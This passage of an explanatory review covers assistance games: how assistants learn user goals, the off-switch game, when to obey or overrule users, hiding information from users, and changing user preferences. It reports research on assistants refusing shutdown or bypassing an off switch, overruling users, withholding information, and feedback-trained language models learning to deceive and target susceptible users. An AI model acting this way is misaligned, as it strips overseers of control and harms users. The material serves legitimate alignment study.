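| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games with the expert to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated user for as long as training lasted. The researchers tried 540 combinations of fine-tuning settings, but that does not replace a larger set of examples.

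Human participants then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the user removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

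These experiments show that a single policy can learn and help at the same time in a large task, and that people notice the benefit. None of the other assistants inferred the plan first and then built the house, so the experiments do not show that learning while helping works better than learning first.

### Ratings of single replies

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward learning. People compare replies, usually by judging two versions of a conversation that differ only in the last reply. The developers fit a reward function to these judgements, and the model learns to produce replies that score highly.

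When each reply is scored separately, a clarifying question is unlikely to score higher than a guess. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the more likely one has a probability of 0.6. A suitable answer is worth 1. If the model guesses wrong, the user has to read the unsuitable answer and explain the mistake, which reduces the final value to 0.5. If the model asks first, the extra exchange reduces the value to 0.9. Over the whole conversation, guessing is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8 on average, less than asking. But as a single reply, the guess is worth 0.6 and the question is worth 0 because it contains no answer. A model trained on the single-reply scores will always guess, even though the user would be better off with a question whenever the more likely meaning has a probability below 0.8.

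The problem comes from what people are asked to judge, not from human feedback itself. In the interview, Shah separates how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and notes that human feedback can also produce a single-policy assistant. For that, the feedback would have to cover what happens after the reply. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the hindsight ratings covered the purchase that followed a conversation.

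Laidlaw and colleagues did not include full RLHF among their Minecraft assistants, partly because single actions in the game are hard to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it isn't easy to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

### Practice conversations

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating the user's and assistant's messages as actions in an assistance game. The goals would be written descriptions of tasks, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice.

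Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model in much this way. For each possible reply, a second model plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward of a reply = E[ task success − cost of length + engagement ]

The task success score compares the final result with a known solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit of 1, and another language model rates engagement between 0 and 1. The simulated user and the scoring use the goal, while the assistant sees only the conversation. The method therefore approximates a best response to a simulated user with a hidden goal.

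The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They compared the trained version with the original and with the original under an instruction to ask questions. The table gives the results for one of four training variants, the one with the highest engagement scores on average:

| Task | Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article | similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
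| Programming | share of tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better of the two untrained versions, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Conversations also became shorter. The instruction to ask questions helped a little, but the model then sometimes asked unnecessarily.

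Engagement rose much more, for example from 62 to 92 out of 100 when writing articles. This is weaker evidence of better help because the training reward included engagement, and a model can score highly on engagement by asking questions whether or not the answers are useful.

A further experiment on writing articles varied how many future turns counted towards the reward. With no future turns, the formula scores only the immediate reply, on the same qualities. Looking ahead gave better articles, shorter conversations and more engagement, and looking further ahead generally improved the results. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of looking ahead, because the components of the reward, the model and the users stayed the same, although the users were simulated.

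Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people, recruited online, to write documents with either an assistant that had this training or one that did not. People who used the trained assistant reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time. Participants described the untrained assistants as passively agreeing with them. These results suggest that what the model learned from simulated users carries over to real ones, at least for short documents.

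### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments changes only whether the assistant learns first or while helping. De Peuter and Kaski's most successful assistant also left the decisions to the user. Laidlaw and colleagues had no assistant that learned first. Wu and colleagues changed how far ahead the reward extended and did not separately estimate what each user wanted.

A fair test would compare three assistants with the same possible goals, user model, computing time and power to act. Each answer would take the user the same effort. The first assistant would ask its questions and then work alone. The second would update its estimate after every action but plan as if it would learn nothing more by asking, like the assistant in the example of Alice's crust. The third would also update after every action, but it would plan its questions too. Comparing the first two would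 show how much continuous updating helps, and comparing the last two would show how much planning to learn adds.

The test should include tasks in which people can state their wishes at the start and tasks in which they can't. If the third assistant does better only on the second kind, designers could avoid its extra computation whenever a few questions at the beginning are enough.

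## Should the assistant overrule a user it believes mistaken?

The formula for the best assistance does not reward obedience in itself. If a user asks for the wrong file and the assistant opens the right one, J_U rises even though the assistant disobeyed. An assistant that maximises J_U obeys only when it expects obedience to help, so whether it should overrule the user depends partly on calculation.

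### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case in which an assistant is considering an action. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The user knows what the action is worth to them, while the assistant has only a belief about it. Switching off is worth 0.

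Suppose the action is to delete some files that look like duplicates. The assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to their being duplicates, in which case deleting them is worth +4, and 0.4 to their being originals, in which case it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth

0.6 · 4 − 0.4 · 5 = 0.4

on average. If the assistant asks a user who always judges rightly, the good deletions go ahead and the bad ones don't, so asking is worth 0.6 · 4 = 2.4. With such a user, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, because a refusal only ever prevents a loss.

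Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of files they are. Asking is then worth

0.6 · 4 · (1 − e) − 0.4 · 5 · e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

This is more than 0.4 as long as e is below about 0.45. When the assistant is more confident, asking is better only if the user makes fewer errors. If the assistant gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 3.55 and asking is worth 3.8 − 4.05e, so asking is better only while e is below about 0.06. If it is certain that the action is worth 4, asking is worth 4(1 − e), which is never more than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that deferring is never optimal when the user makes errors and the assistant has no uncertainty.

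In the original game, the user is noisily rational and mostly errs when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the assistant's belief about the action's value be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the gain from asking is then

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(reversal).

The first term is the benefit of the user's judgement, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if reversals, meaning decisions against its best guess, were random. The slope is the rate at which the user becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. If the user's decisions are unrelated to the action's value, the slope is zero and the assistant has no reason to ask.

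One of their examples is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler has a poor one, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

If designers make an assistant safer by making it doubt everything, they also make it less useful. In simulations, the user's return was highest when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the assistant more willing to ask but reduced the user's return, and the reduction grew with the number of actions the assistant had to choose from.

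The result also depends on how simple the game is. The Alignment Forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the game lasts one round, so an assistant that lets the user switch it off gives up no later chance to learn or help. The game also has no penalty for asking questions. With e = 0.3, asking about the files is worth 1.08, 0.68 more than acting, so asking would not be worthwhile if the time and attention it took reduced the user's reward by 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the user's decision is the assistant's only source of information. If it had other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

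### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a user who gives an order at every step. The assistant may carry out the order or do something else. Either way, it treats the order as evidence about θ. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the user gets, on average, compared with an assistant that always obeys:

advantage = E[ reward of the assistant's action − reward of the order ]

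If the assistant has the right model, the best policy never has a negative advantage over always obeying, since always obeying is one of the policies it could choose. The advantage is zero only if the user never gives a wrong order, so that the best policy is to obey every time. With any other user, the assistant eventually follows only the orders that are in fact best. Users who make more errors have more to gain in the end, but the assistant takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

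A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose a user chooses trains by speed, price and quiet, but the assistant's model includes only speed and price. Most of the user's orders show that they like fast, cheap trains. When they order a slow, expensive train because it is quiet, the assistant can explain this only as a mistake, so it books the fast one. Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that an assistant with such an incomplete model may keep choosing badly however many orders it sees.

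In Milli and colleagues' simulations, an assistant that didn't consider some of the features the user cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and the user could be better off with one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. An assistant that also considers the colour of the carriages, for example, obeys more at first and learns over time that the colour doesn't matter.

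If the assistant ignores its initial belief and uses the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, a wrong estimate of how often the user errs need not affect its choice of action. In the model, changing the assumed error rate scales every estimated preference by the same factor, so the ranking of actions does not change. This does not hold for an assistant that combines the orders with an initial belief, as the best policy requires. Milli and colleagues therefore see a case for the simpler estimate even though it is not optimal.

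The assistant can also detect when its model is missing features. If the model has the right features, the simpler estimate from a single order will almost always recommend that same order. The assistant can therefore obey for a trial period and check how often the estimate matches the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing features, and the assistant should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience until their models are more reliable.

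### If the assistant's beliefs are wrong

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong with the assistant. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an assistant whose obedience comes from its uncertainty may stop obeying in exactly these cases.

In the duplicate files example, suppose the true probability that deletion is good is 0.6, but the designer has built in 0.95. The user errs 10% of the time. The assistant calculates that asking is worthwhile only if the user errs at most 6% of the time, so it deletes the files without asking. Asking would have raised the user's average reward from 0.4 to 1.96.

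In Carey's example, an assistant can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. In one case out of ten, the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the assistant calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the user orders. The user therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases bring at most 2 each, so they cannot make up for this loss.

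Now suppose the user can order a shutdown after the assistant has set off on the risky path. The faulty assistant refuses because both values it considers possible are above 0, so nothing it could learn from the order would change its decision. If the programmers instead make it shut down on command without any calculation, the user can order the safe option and shut the assistant down if it disobeys. The expected reward is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9.

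The fixed command works only if the assistant can't bypass it. If another route avoids the point where the user can shut it down, the faulty assistant will take it. A large reward for shutting down would also make the sound assistants shut down. Compensating the assistant for exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

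*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Another reply is that the trial period catches some wrong models. Carey answers that it doesn't catch all of them. Suppose the assistant can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The user keeps ordering the good one. The assistant predicts every order correctly and passes its own check, then keeps performing the bad action forever. If the good action is to shut down, the user can never stop the assistant.

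The two sides are closer than *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests when it describes the debate as one over whether the approach has a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues want assistants to lean towards obedience, and Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a suitable off switch within an assistance game. He wants a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and an assistant that has no reason to remove that module even if the assistant's prior or reward function is wrong. His example is a strong argument for such a module, since an assistant cannot use its own beliefs to guard against every error in those beliefs. The example doesn't show that the assistant should also obey every ordinary order.

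### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files and the assistant has a piece of code that may do it. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

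| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields +2. The average reward is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the two share a goal and the user makes no errors, the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without asking the user.

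Garber and colleagues prove that when one party knows everything the other knows, some optimal policy leaves every decision to that party. Under such a policy, the assistant always asks if that party is the user and never asks if it is the assistant. When each party knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask a user who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33.

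Communication can remove the conflict. If the assistant in the first example tells the user which kind of code it has, the user can make every decision correctly, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But the assistant must be able to pass on everything it observes. A channel that carries only part of this can make the assistant ask less often than it would with no channel. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in an assistance game will respect shutdown under four conditions, including that the assistant knows what the user has observed and that the user never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

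### Hiding something from the user

An assistant can also steer a decision by limiting what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* calls an action interfering if it leaves the user with less information than another action that would have the same effect on the world. Such an action can be optimal even when the assistant has exactly the same goals as the user.

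The assistant may know something it cannot tell the user. For example, a user may be choosing from a list of software versions, some of which won't work with their other programs. An assistant that can't explain this can remove those versions from the list. It doesn't need to do so if it has no private information or can communicate freely. A user who knows the assistant's rule loses nothing here, and the policy as a whole gives them more information, because the shortened list tells them which versions work.

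The assistant may also want to learn what the user prefers. If the available options would all produce the same choice, it can learn more by making them look different. It doesn't need to do this if the user can state their preferences or makes choices meant to inform the assistant.

The third reason is that users make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, leaving the user to value that setting at its average of 4. A noisily rational user with a precision of 1 gets an average reward of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, the user makes most of their errors when the difference is only 1, and the summary doesn't reveal when the difference is that small. Better communication doesn't help here, because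 neither party has any private information.

These results describe what could be optimal in a model, and the experiments used only simulated users. Real communication takes effort and people misunderstand it, so an assistant may still need to hide things even where messages are possible. The paper suggests that an assistant could disclose when it is hiding something and let the user override it. For the software list, a line such as "four incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them would be enough.

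### Considered interest and the user's own choice

People can accept all of these calculations and still disagree about whether an assistant should overrule anyone.

Some people think the assistant should serve the user's considered interest, meaning what the user would choose with good information, enough time and no slips. An assistant that always obeys lets people suffer from errors it could have prevented, and this harms the people who make the most errors most. Users may even want the assistant to resist them. Someone who keeps opening a news site instead of their tax return might ask the assistant on Sunday to block the site on Monday. If they then demand the site on Monday, the assistant can't follow both requests.

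Others think competent adults should decide about their own affairs, even if they decide badly. They have to live with the result, and many people value making the decision themselves. An assistant that overrules them treats them as unfit to run their own lives. Also, nobody has observed their considered interest. Since the same behaviour can reflect either a preference or a mistake, an assistant can describe any refusal as a mistake and claim to be serving the user's real wishes.

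The answer depends on the kind of mistake. If a user's finger slips and the assistant opens the file they meant, hardly anyone would object. A driver who overestimates the risk of an accident is wrong about a fact, and the assistant can often tell them so. The two positions differ most when the user understands the facts and wants something the assistant considers bad for them. In the tax form example, whether staying idle is a mistake depends on how much weight the user's future should have.

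The formula can represent the value of choosing in two ways. One is to subtract a penalty m from J_U whenever the assistant acts without permission. With m = 1, deleting the duplicate files without permission is worth −0.6 instead of 0.4. Switching off is then better than deleting them, and asking is better than both until the user's error rate e reaches about 0.55. Above that rate, the assistant switches off instead of asking, so the user still has no say in what it proposes, but it no longer deletes anything without permission. If the stakes were high enough, however, the benefit of acting would outweigh m.

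The other way is to maximise J_U only over policies that respect the user's refusals. No benefit can then outweigh a refusal, so the user sometimes loses reward. If the assistant is right that an action is worth 4 and the user wrongly refuses 10% of the time, asking reduces the user's reward by 0.4 on average. People who hold the second position accept this loss, at least when the harm falls mainly on the user.

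Some of the dispute is about facts. The most important is how often the assistant is right when the two disagree, which can be much less often than it is right in general. Suppose there are two options, the user picks the better one 90% of the time and the assistant 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right with probability

0.95 · 0.10 / (0.95 · 0.10 + 0.05 · 0.90) = 0.68.

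The assistant is therefore wrong in about a third of its disagreements with the user. If its true accuracy is 85%, it is right in only 39% of them, and overruling the user does harm on average when wrongly overruling and wrongly deferring are equally bad. So designers should test assistants specifically on cases where they disagree with users.

Whether to overrule the user also depends on whether the user can undo the action and whether a milder measure would be enough. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant makes proposals and learns from the user's response, while the user stays in control. If a warning corrects most mistakes, overruling adds little. Overruling users may also lead them to disengage or switch the assistant off, the risk considered in *When not to help*, and the assistant may then lose the chance to help with later decisions.

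Suppose all these facts favoured the assistant: it is always right when it disagrees with a user, warnings don't work, and users stay with it after being overruled. The first position then implies that it should overrule them, while the second still leaves a competent user's decisions about their own life to the user. More data on how often the assistant is wrong or how often users return would not settle this, because the two sides already agree on the data and differ over how much a person's own choice should count.

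## What if the user changes in response to the assistant?

The formula for the best assistance keeps π_U fixed while it compares policies for the assistant, but real users adapt. They learn which suggestions to trust, discover what they like, come to like something else, or forget how to do a task that the assistant now does for them. Each of these changes causes a different problem for the formula.

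### A moving target, and whose work it was

Gori and colleagues describe two technical difficulties for an assistant that treats the user as part of the environment. First, the transition probabilities it faces depend on the user's policy, π_U, so when the user changes π_U, the same action in the same state has different results, even though the task is the same. Second, standard learning algorithms assume that these probabilities stay constant. When the probabilities change, the algorithms lose their guarantees and may never settle on the best policy, because the best policy keeps changing too.

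The other difficulty is that the assistant cannot tell its own contribution from the user's, so a poor choice by the assistant can look like a good one because the user has learned to work around it. Gori and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an autocorrect function keeps changing the surname "Thier" to "Their", and the user types this name ten times a day. At first they undo every change. After a week they start to write the name in capitals, which takes one extra keystroke each time but which the function leaves alone. The number of undone corrections falls from ten a day to none. The function appears to have improved, although its policy is the same and the user still types ten more keystrokes a day than they would without it.

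The comparison has to last until the user has also adapted to the assistant's absence. Switching the function off for a day would not expose the problem, because the user would keep typing capitals out of habit.

Gori and colleagues recommend modelling the user as a second agent who reacts to the assistant. For example, the assistant could keep separate models of novices and experts and infer which fits the current user. This explains some variation that would otherwise look like noise, but takes more computation.

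### Carrying a table with someone who may give way

A more specific fix is to model how the user adapts. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues study a user and a robotic assistant carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table in either direction, but they are more likely to succeed if the assistant faces the door, because its sensors then cover the exit. The user doesn't know this and may prefer the other direction. If the two disagree, the table doesn't move.

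In the model, the user follows a plan for one of the two directions and remembers only the last k steps. If the assistant has been following the other plan, the user switches to it with probability α, their *adaptability*, and otherwise keeps their own. The user's behaviour changes during the task according to a fixed rule, so the assistant can include the recent history in the state and treat α as a hidden constant, much like θ on the first view. The problem is then a POMDP again.

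The study allowed the user's adaptability α, the probability that they give way, to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If all five values are equally likely at first, the assistant expects the user to give way with probability 0.5. If the user insists once, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 0.25, and if they insist again, to about 0.17. If they give way the first time, it rises to 0.75. The assistant pushes for the better direction as long as the user seems likely enough to follow, and otherwise goes along with the user.

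The experiment used a simulated table and 69 people recruited online, all of whom initially preferred the worse direction. With the adaptive assistant, 57% switched to the better one, compared with only 26% with an assistant that had first swapped roles with them to learn their preference. A third assistant always insisted on the better direction, so everyone had to switch to finish the task, but participants rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one.

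In a pilot study that set the length of the user's memory, k, to 1, the user and the assistant sometimes kept swapping plans, like pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When users returned to their own plan, the assistant concluded that they were giving way, because it had just been following that plan itself. This happened in 23% of cases. Setting k to 3 described people's behaviour well in this task. A longer memory makes the problem exponentially larger and the assistant slower to notice a change.

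*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to a robot arm that the user steers towards one of two bottles. The user cannot block the arm, so an assistant rewarded only for the bottle would ignore them. The assistant therefore receives 11 points for the better bottle, 10 for the other and a penalty of up to 0.32 for each step in which it appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. At the full penalty, a little over three steps of disagreement cancel out the advantage of the better bottle.

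In the last of three trials, nine of 16 participants with an adaptive assistant steered towards the assistant's bottle instead of the one they had first preferred. With an assistant that followed the user, only two of 17 ever changed. Participants trusted these two assistants about equally, and trusted the adaptive one more than one that ignored them.

However, neither bottle was better. The researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then declared the other optimal. The participants who gave way raised the assistant's return, J_A, but nothing in the experiment shows that they raised their own, J_U. Giving way helps a user who lacks a relevant fact, as with the view of the door, but the same model would also describe a user who gives way to an assistant that is wrong.

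### Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

What the user learns may also concern their own reward. In the bandit problem of Chan and colleagues, where only the user sees the payoffs, the user asks for an option in each round and the assistant may choose a different one. The measure of failure is the regret,

regret = Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t}),

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ_{a_t} that of the option chosen in round t.

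Suppose a user knows that their usual lunch is good half of the time. A new dish would be good 80% of the time, but they have never tried it. They try it once, then always ask for whichever dish has the better record. There is a 20% chance that the first try disappoints them, which leaves the new dish with a record of zero, so they never ask for it again. In that case, an assistant that takes the most frequent request to be the user's preference will order the usual lunch forever, and the user will get 0.3 fewer good lunches a day on average than with the new dish.

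The assistant can avoid this by ordering every dish now and then, less and less often but without ever stopping. The user's records become accurate, their requests shift to the best dish, and the assistant orders that dish the rest of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero for any user who asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

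People who learn well alone are not necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best option. But each of their requests reveals how the last round went, so the assistant can choose as well as if it had seen the payoffs. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this user had a regret of 3.5 with help, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. The gap arose because the researchers could train the assistant only approximately.

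They also trained an assistant on the false assumption that users already know the best option and miss it only by accident. The table gives the change in total reward, compared with no help, when each option pays 0 or 1:

| How the simulated user learns | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that ignores learning |
|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
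| Asks for each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored the user's learning did worse than no assistant in four of the five cases, because it mistook the user's early experiments for settled preferences. The loss in the last row for the assistant with the right model is again due to imperfect training, since it could have matched the user by granting every request.

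The model of learning doesn't have to be exact. The assistant trained for the first kind of user in the table also helped the next three. But wrong models of learning often did harm, and all the users were simulated, so the results don't show which model would suit real people.

### Five of one thing or nine of another

In the lunch example, the user's taste stays the same and only their knowledge of it improves. Now suppose the taste itself can change. A user likes chamber music, and the assistant can supply enough of it for a reward of 5 a week. If it plays dance music for a week instead, the user's taste changes, and from then on it can supply dance music worth 9 a week. The old taste scores dance music at 0, and the new taste scores chamber music at 0:

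| What the assistant plays each week | Scored by the earlier taste | Scored by the later taste |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber music | 5 | 0 |
| Dance music | 0 | 9 |

Changing the user is the best thing the assistant can do when judged by the user's later taste, and the worst when judged by the earlier one. Better inference would not resolve this conflict, because the assistant in this example already knows both tastes perfectly.

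J_U adds up the reward the user receives at each step, which suggests scoring each week by the user's taste that week. Dance music then brings 0 in the first week and 9 in each later week. Its total over n weeks is 9(n − 1), compared with 5n for chamber music, so dance music has the higher total over three or more weeks. An assistant that maximises J_U over a month will therefore change the user's taste.

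*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which users' reward functions can come to match the assistant's as they watch it act. The assistant may even fail on purpose so that they learn something. Such a model doesn't distinguish between users learning a fact and acquiring a taste.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general formalism. In their *dynamic reward MDP*, the assistant's action affects both the state and the reward parameter, through a transition function

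T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a_A).

Here θ includes anything that affects how the user judges outcomes, such as beliefs and emotions. We can use each θ to score every step, including steps the user takes while they have a different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every θ the user could come to have. Adding θ to the state does not remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ to use for scoring each step.

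Influence here means changing the probabilities of the tastes the user will have over time, compared with an assistant that does nothing. An objective gives the assistant an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the user.

### Eight ways to score a changing taste

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules. The table applies each rule to ten weeks of music, assuming that the user would keep liking chamber music if the assistant did nothing.

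| Scoring rule | What the assistant plays | Main objection of Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each week by that week's taste | Dance music (81 against 50) | Rewards the assistant for making users easier to satisfy |
| Every week by the final taste | Dance music (90 against 50) | Gives even more licence to influence, since earlier tastes don't count |
| Every week by the initial taste | Chamber music (50 against 0) | Can lock users into old tastes or make them unhappy later |
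| Each week by the taste the user would have had without the assistant | Chamber music | Gives up on improving how the user would have developed, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Each week by that week's taste, but tastes must develop as they would without the assistant | Chamber music | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Only the next step, by the present taste | Chamber music (5 against 0) | Makes the assistant less capable, and quick forms of influence can still pay |
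| Every week by one privileged taste | Depends on which taste the designer picks | Someone has to decide which taste is the right one |
| No possible taste may prefer doing nothing | Either | Often permits only doing nothing |

An assistant scored by the user's initial taste can still have a reason to influence the user, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that goes by his initial taste encourages him to write, and keeps doing so even when he is miserable. The privileged taste has the same weakness. If Derek's ambition is the privileged taste, acting on it leads him to stop sharing it.

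The last rule accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every taste the user could come to have. It then excludes any acceptable policy if another acceptable policy scores higher under some tastes and no lower under the rest. In the music example, both choices pass because the music suited to each taste scores no lower than silence under the other. If each scored −10 under the other taste, even a mixture of the two would fail, and the assistant would have to stay silent.

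Several familiar methods come close to one of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each moment by the user's taste at that moment. Learning the reward first and acting on it later can amount to scoring by the user's initial taste. Ratings given in hindsight resemble scoring by the final taste. Hindsight ratings protected shoppers from false claims about televisions, but a listener who has come to love dance music would also rate the change highly.

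Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't remove the problem. With a short horizon, the assistant has less time to influence the user and to benefit from doing so. In the music example, an assistant that plans two weeks ahead doesn't change the user's taste. But an assistant with a short horizon also ignores harms that appear later. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but later make people distrust the recommendations, so only an assistant with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid them.

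Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they examined either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. They also note that the same numbers can describe acceptable and unacceptable influence. If the dance music in the example were replaced with conspiracy theories, most people would call the assistant's influence manipulation, but they would call it education if the assistant were teaching someone to enjoy reading in a new language. Their examples are small and assume that the designer knows how tastes respond to the assistant. In practice, the designer would have to learn that too, and the guarantee for teams that learn together no longer holds once preferences change in response to the players' actions.

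Training on users' feedback can produce influence that nobody intended. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive reactions from simulated users. The models learned to deceive users and to encourage harmful plans when this improved their ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to such tactics, a model could learn to identify those users and target them while behaving well with everyone else. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiments show influence on what users do and how they rate the assistant, not lasting changes in what they want.

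### Better work now, less skill later

Users can also change in what they are able to do. Suppose someone writes a report every week for a job that lasts ten weeks. Without help, their report is worth 6. The assistant can write it for them, which makes it worth 8, or give hints, which makes it worth 7. Users who write alone or with hints keep their skill. Those who leave the writing to the assistant lose practice, and after ten weeks a report they write alone is worth only 2. Suppose also that they then start a new job, where they write a report every week for another ten weeks without an assistant, and that the lost skill doesn't return:

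| Help in the first ten weeks | Return over 10 weeks | Return over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 |
| Hints | 70 | 130 |
| The assistant writes the report | 80 | 100 |

Writing the reports for the user is the best policy if J_U covers only the first job, but the worst of the three if it covers both, in which case giving hints is best. The user loses the same skill in both calculations, but the shorter one ends before the loss has any effect.

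Over a longer horizon, the loss of skill lowers the user's expected reward only if the user will need the skill or values it for its own sake. Let q be the probability that the assistant is unavailable in the second job. Over 20 weeks, having the assistant write the reports is then worth 160 − 60q and having it give hints is worth 140 − 10q, so hints are better only if q is above 0.4. A user who is sure of always having the assistant loses nothing by this measure, unless r_U also includes the satisfaction of being able to write.

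The user's loss of ability cannot be seen in scores measured while they are using the assistant. In the example, those scores stay at 8 while the user's unaided ability falls from 6 to 2. To measure the loss, a trial has to test people without the assistant after a period of use and compare them with similar people who practised without it.

Discounting can make the later loss count for too little, even when the horizon is long enough. Compared with giving hints, having the assistant write the reports gains 1 a week in the first job and loses 4 a week in the second. A weekly discount factor γ multiplies the later loss by γ^10, so the loss outweighs the gain only if 4γ^10 > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.87. If γ is lower, the assistant should write the reports even if it will certainly be unavailable in the second job.
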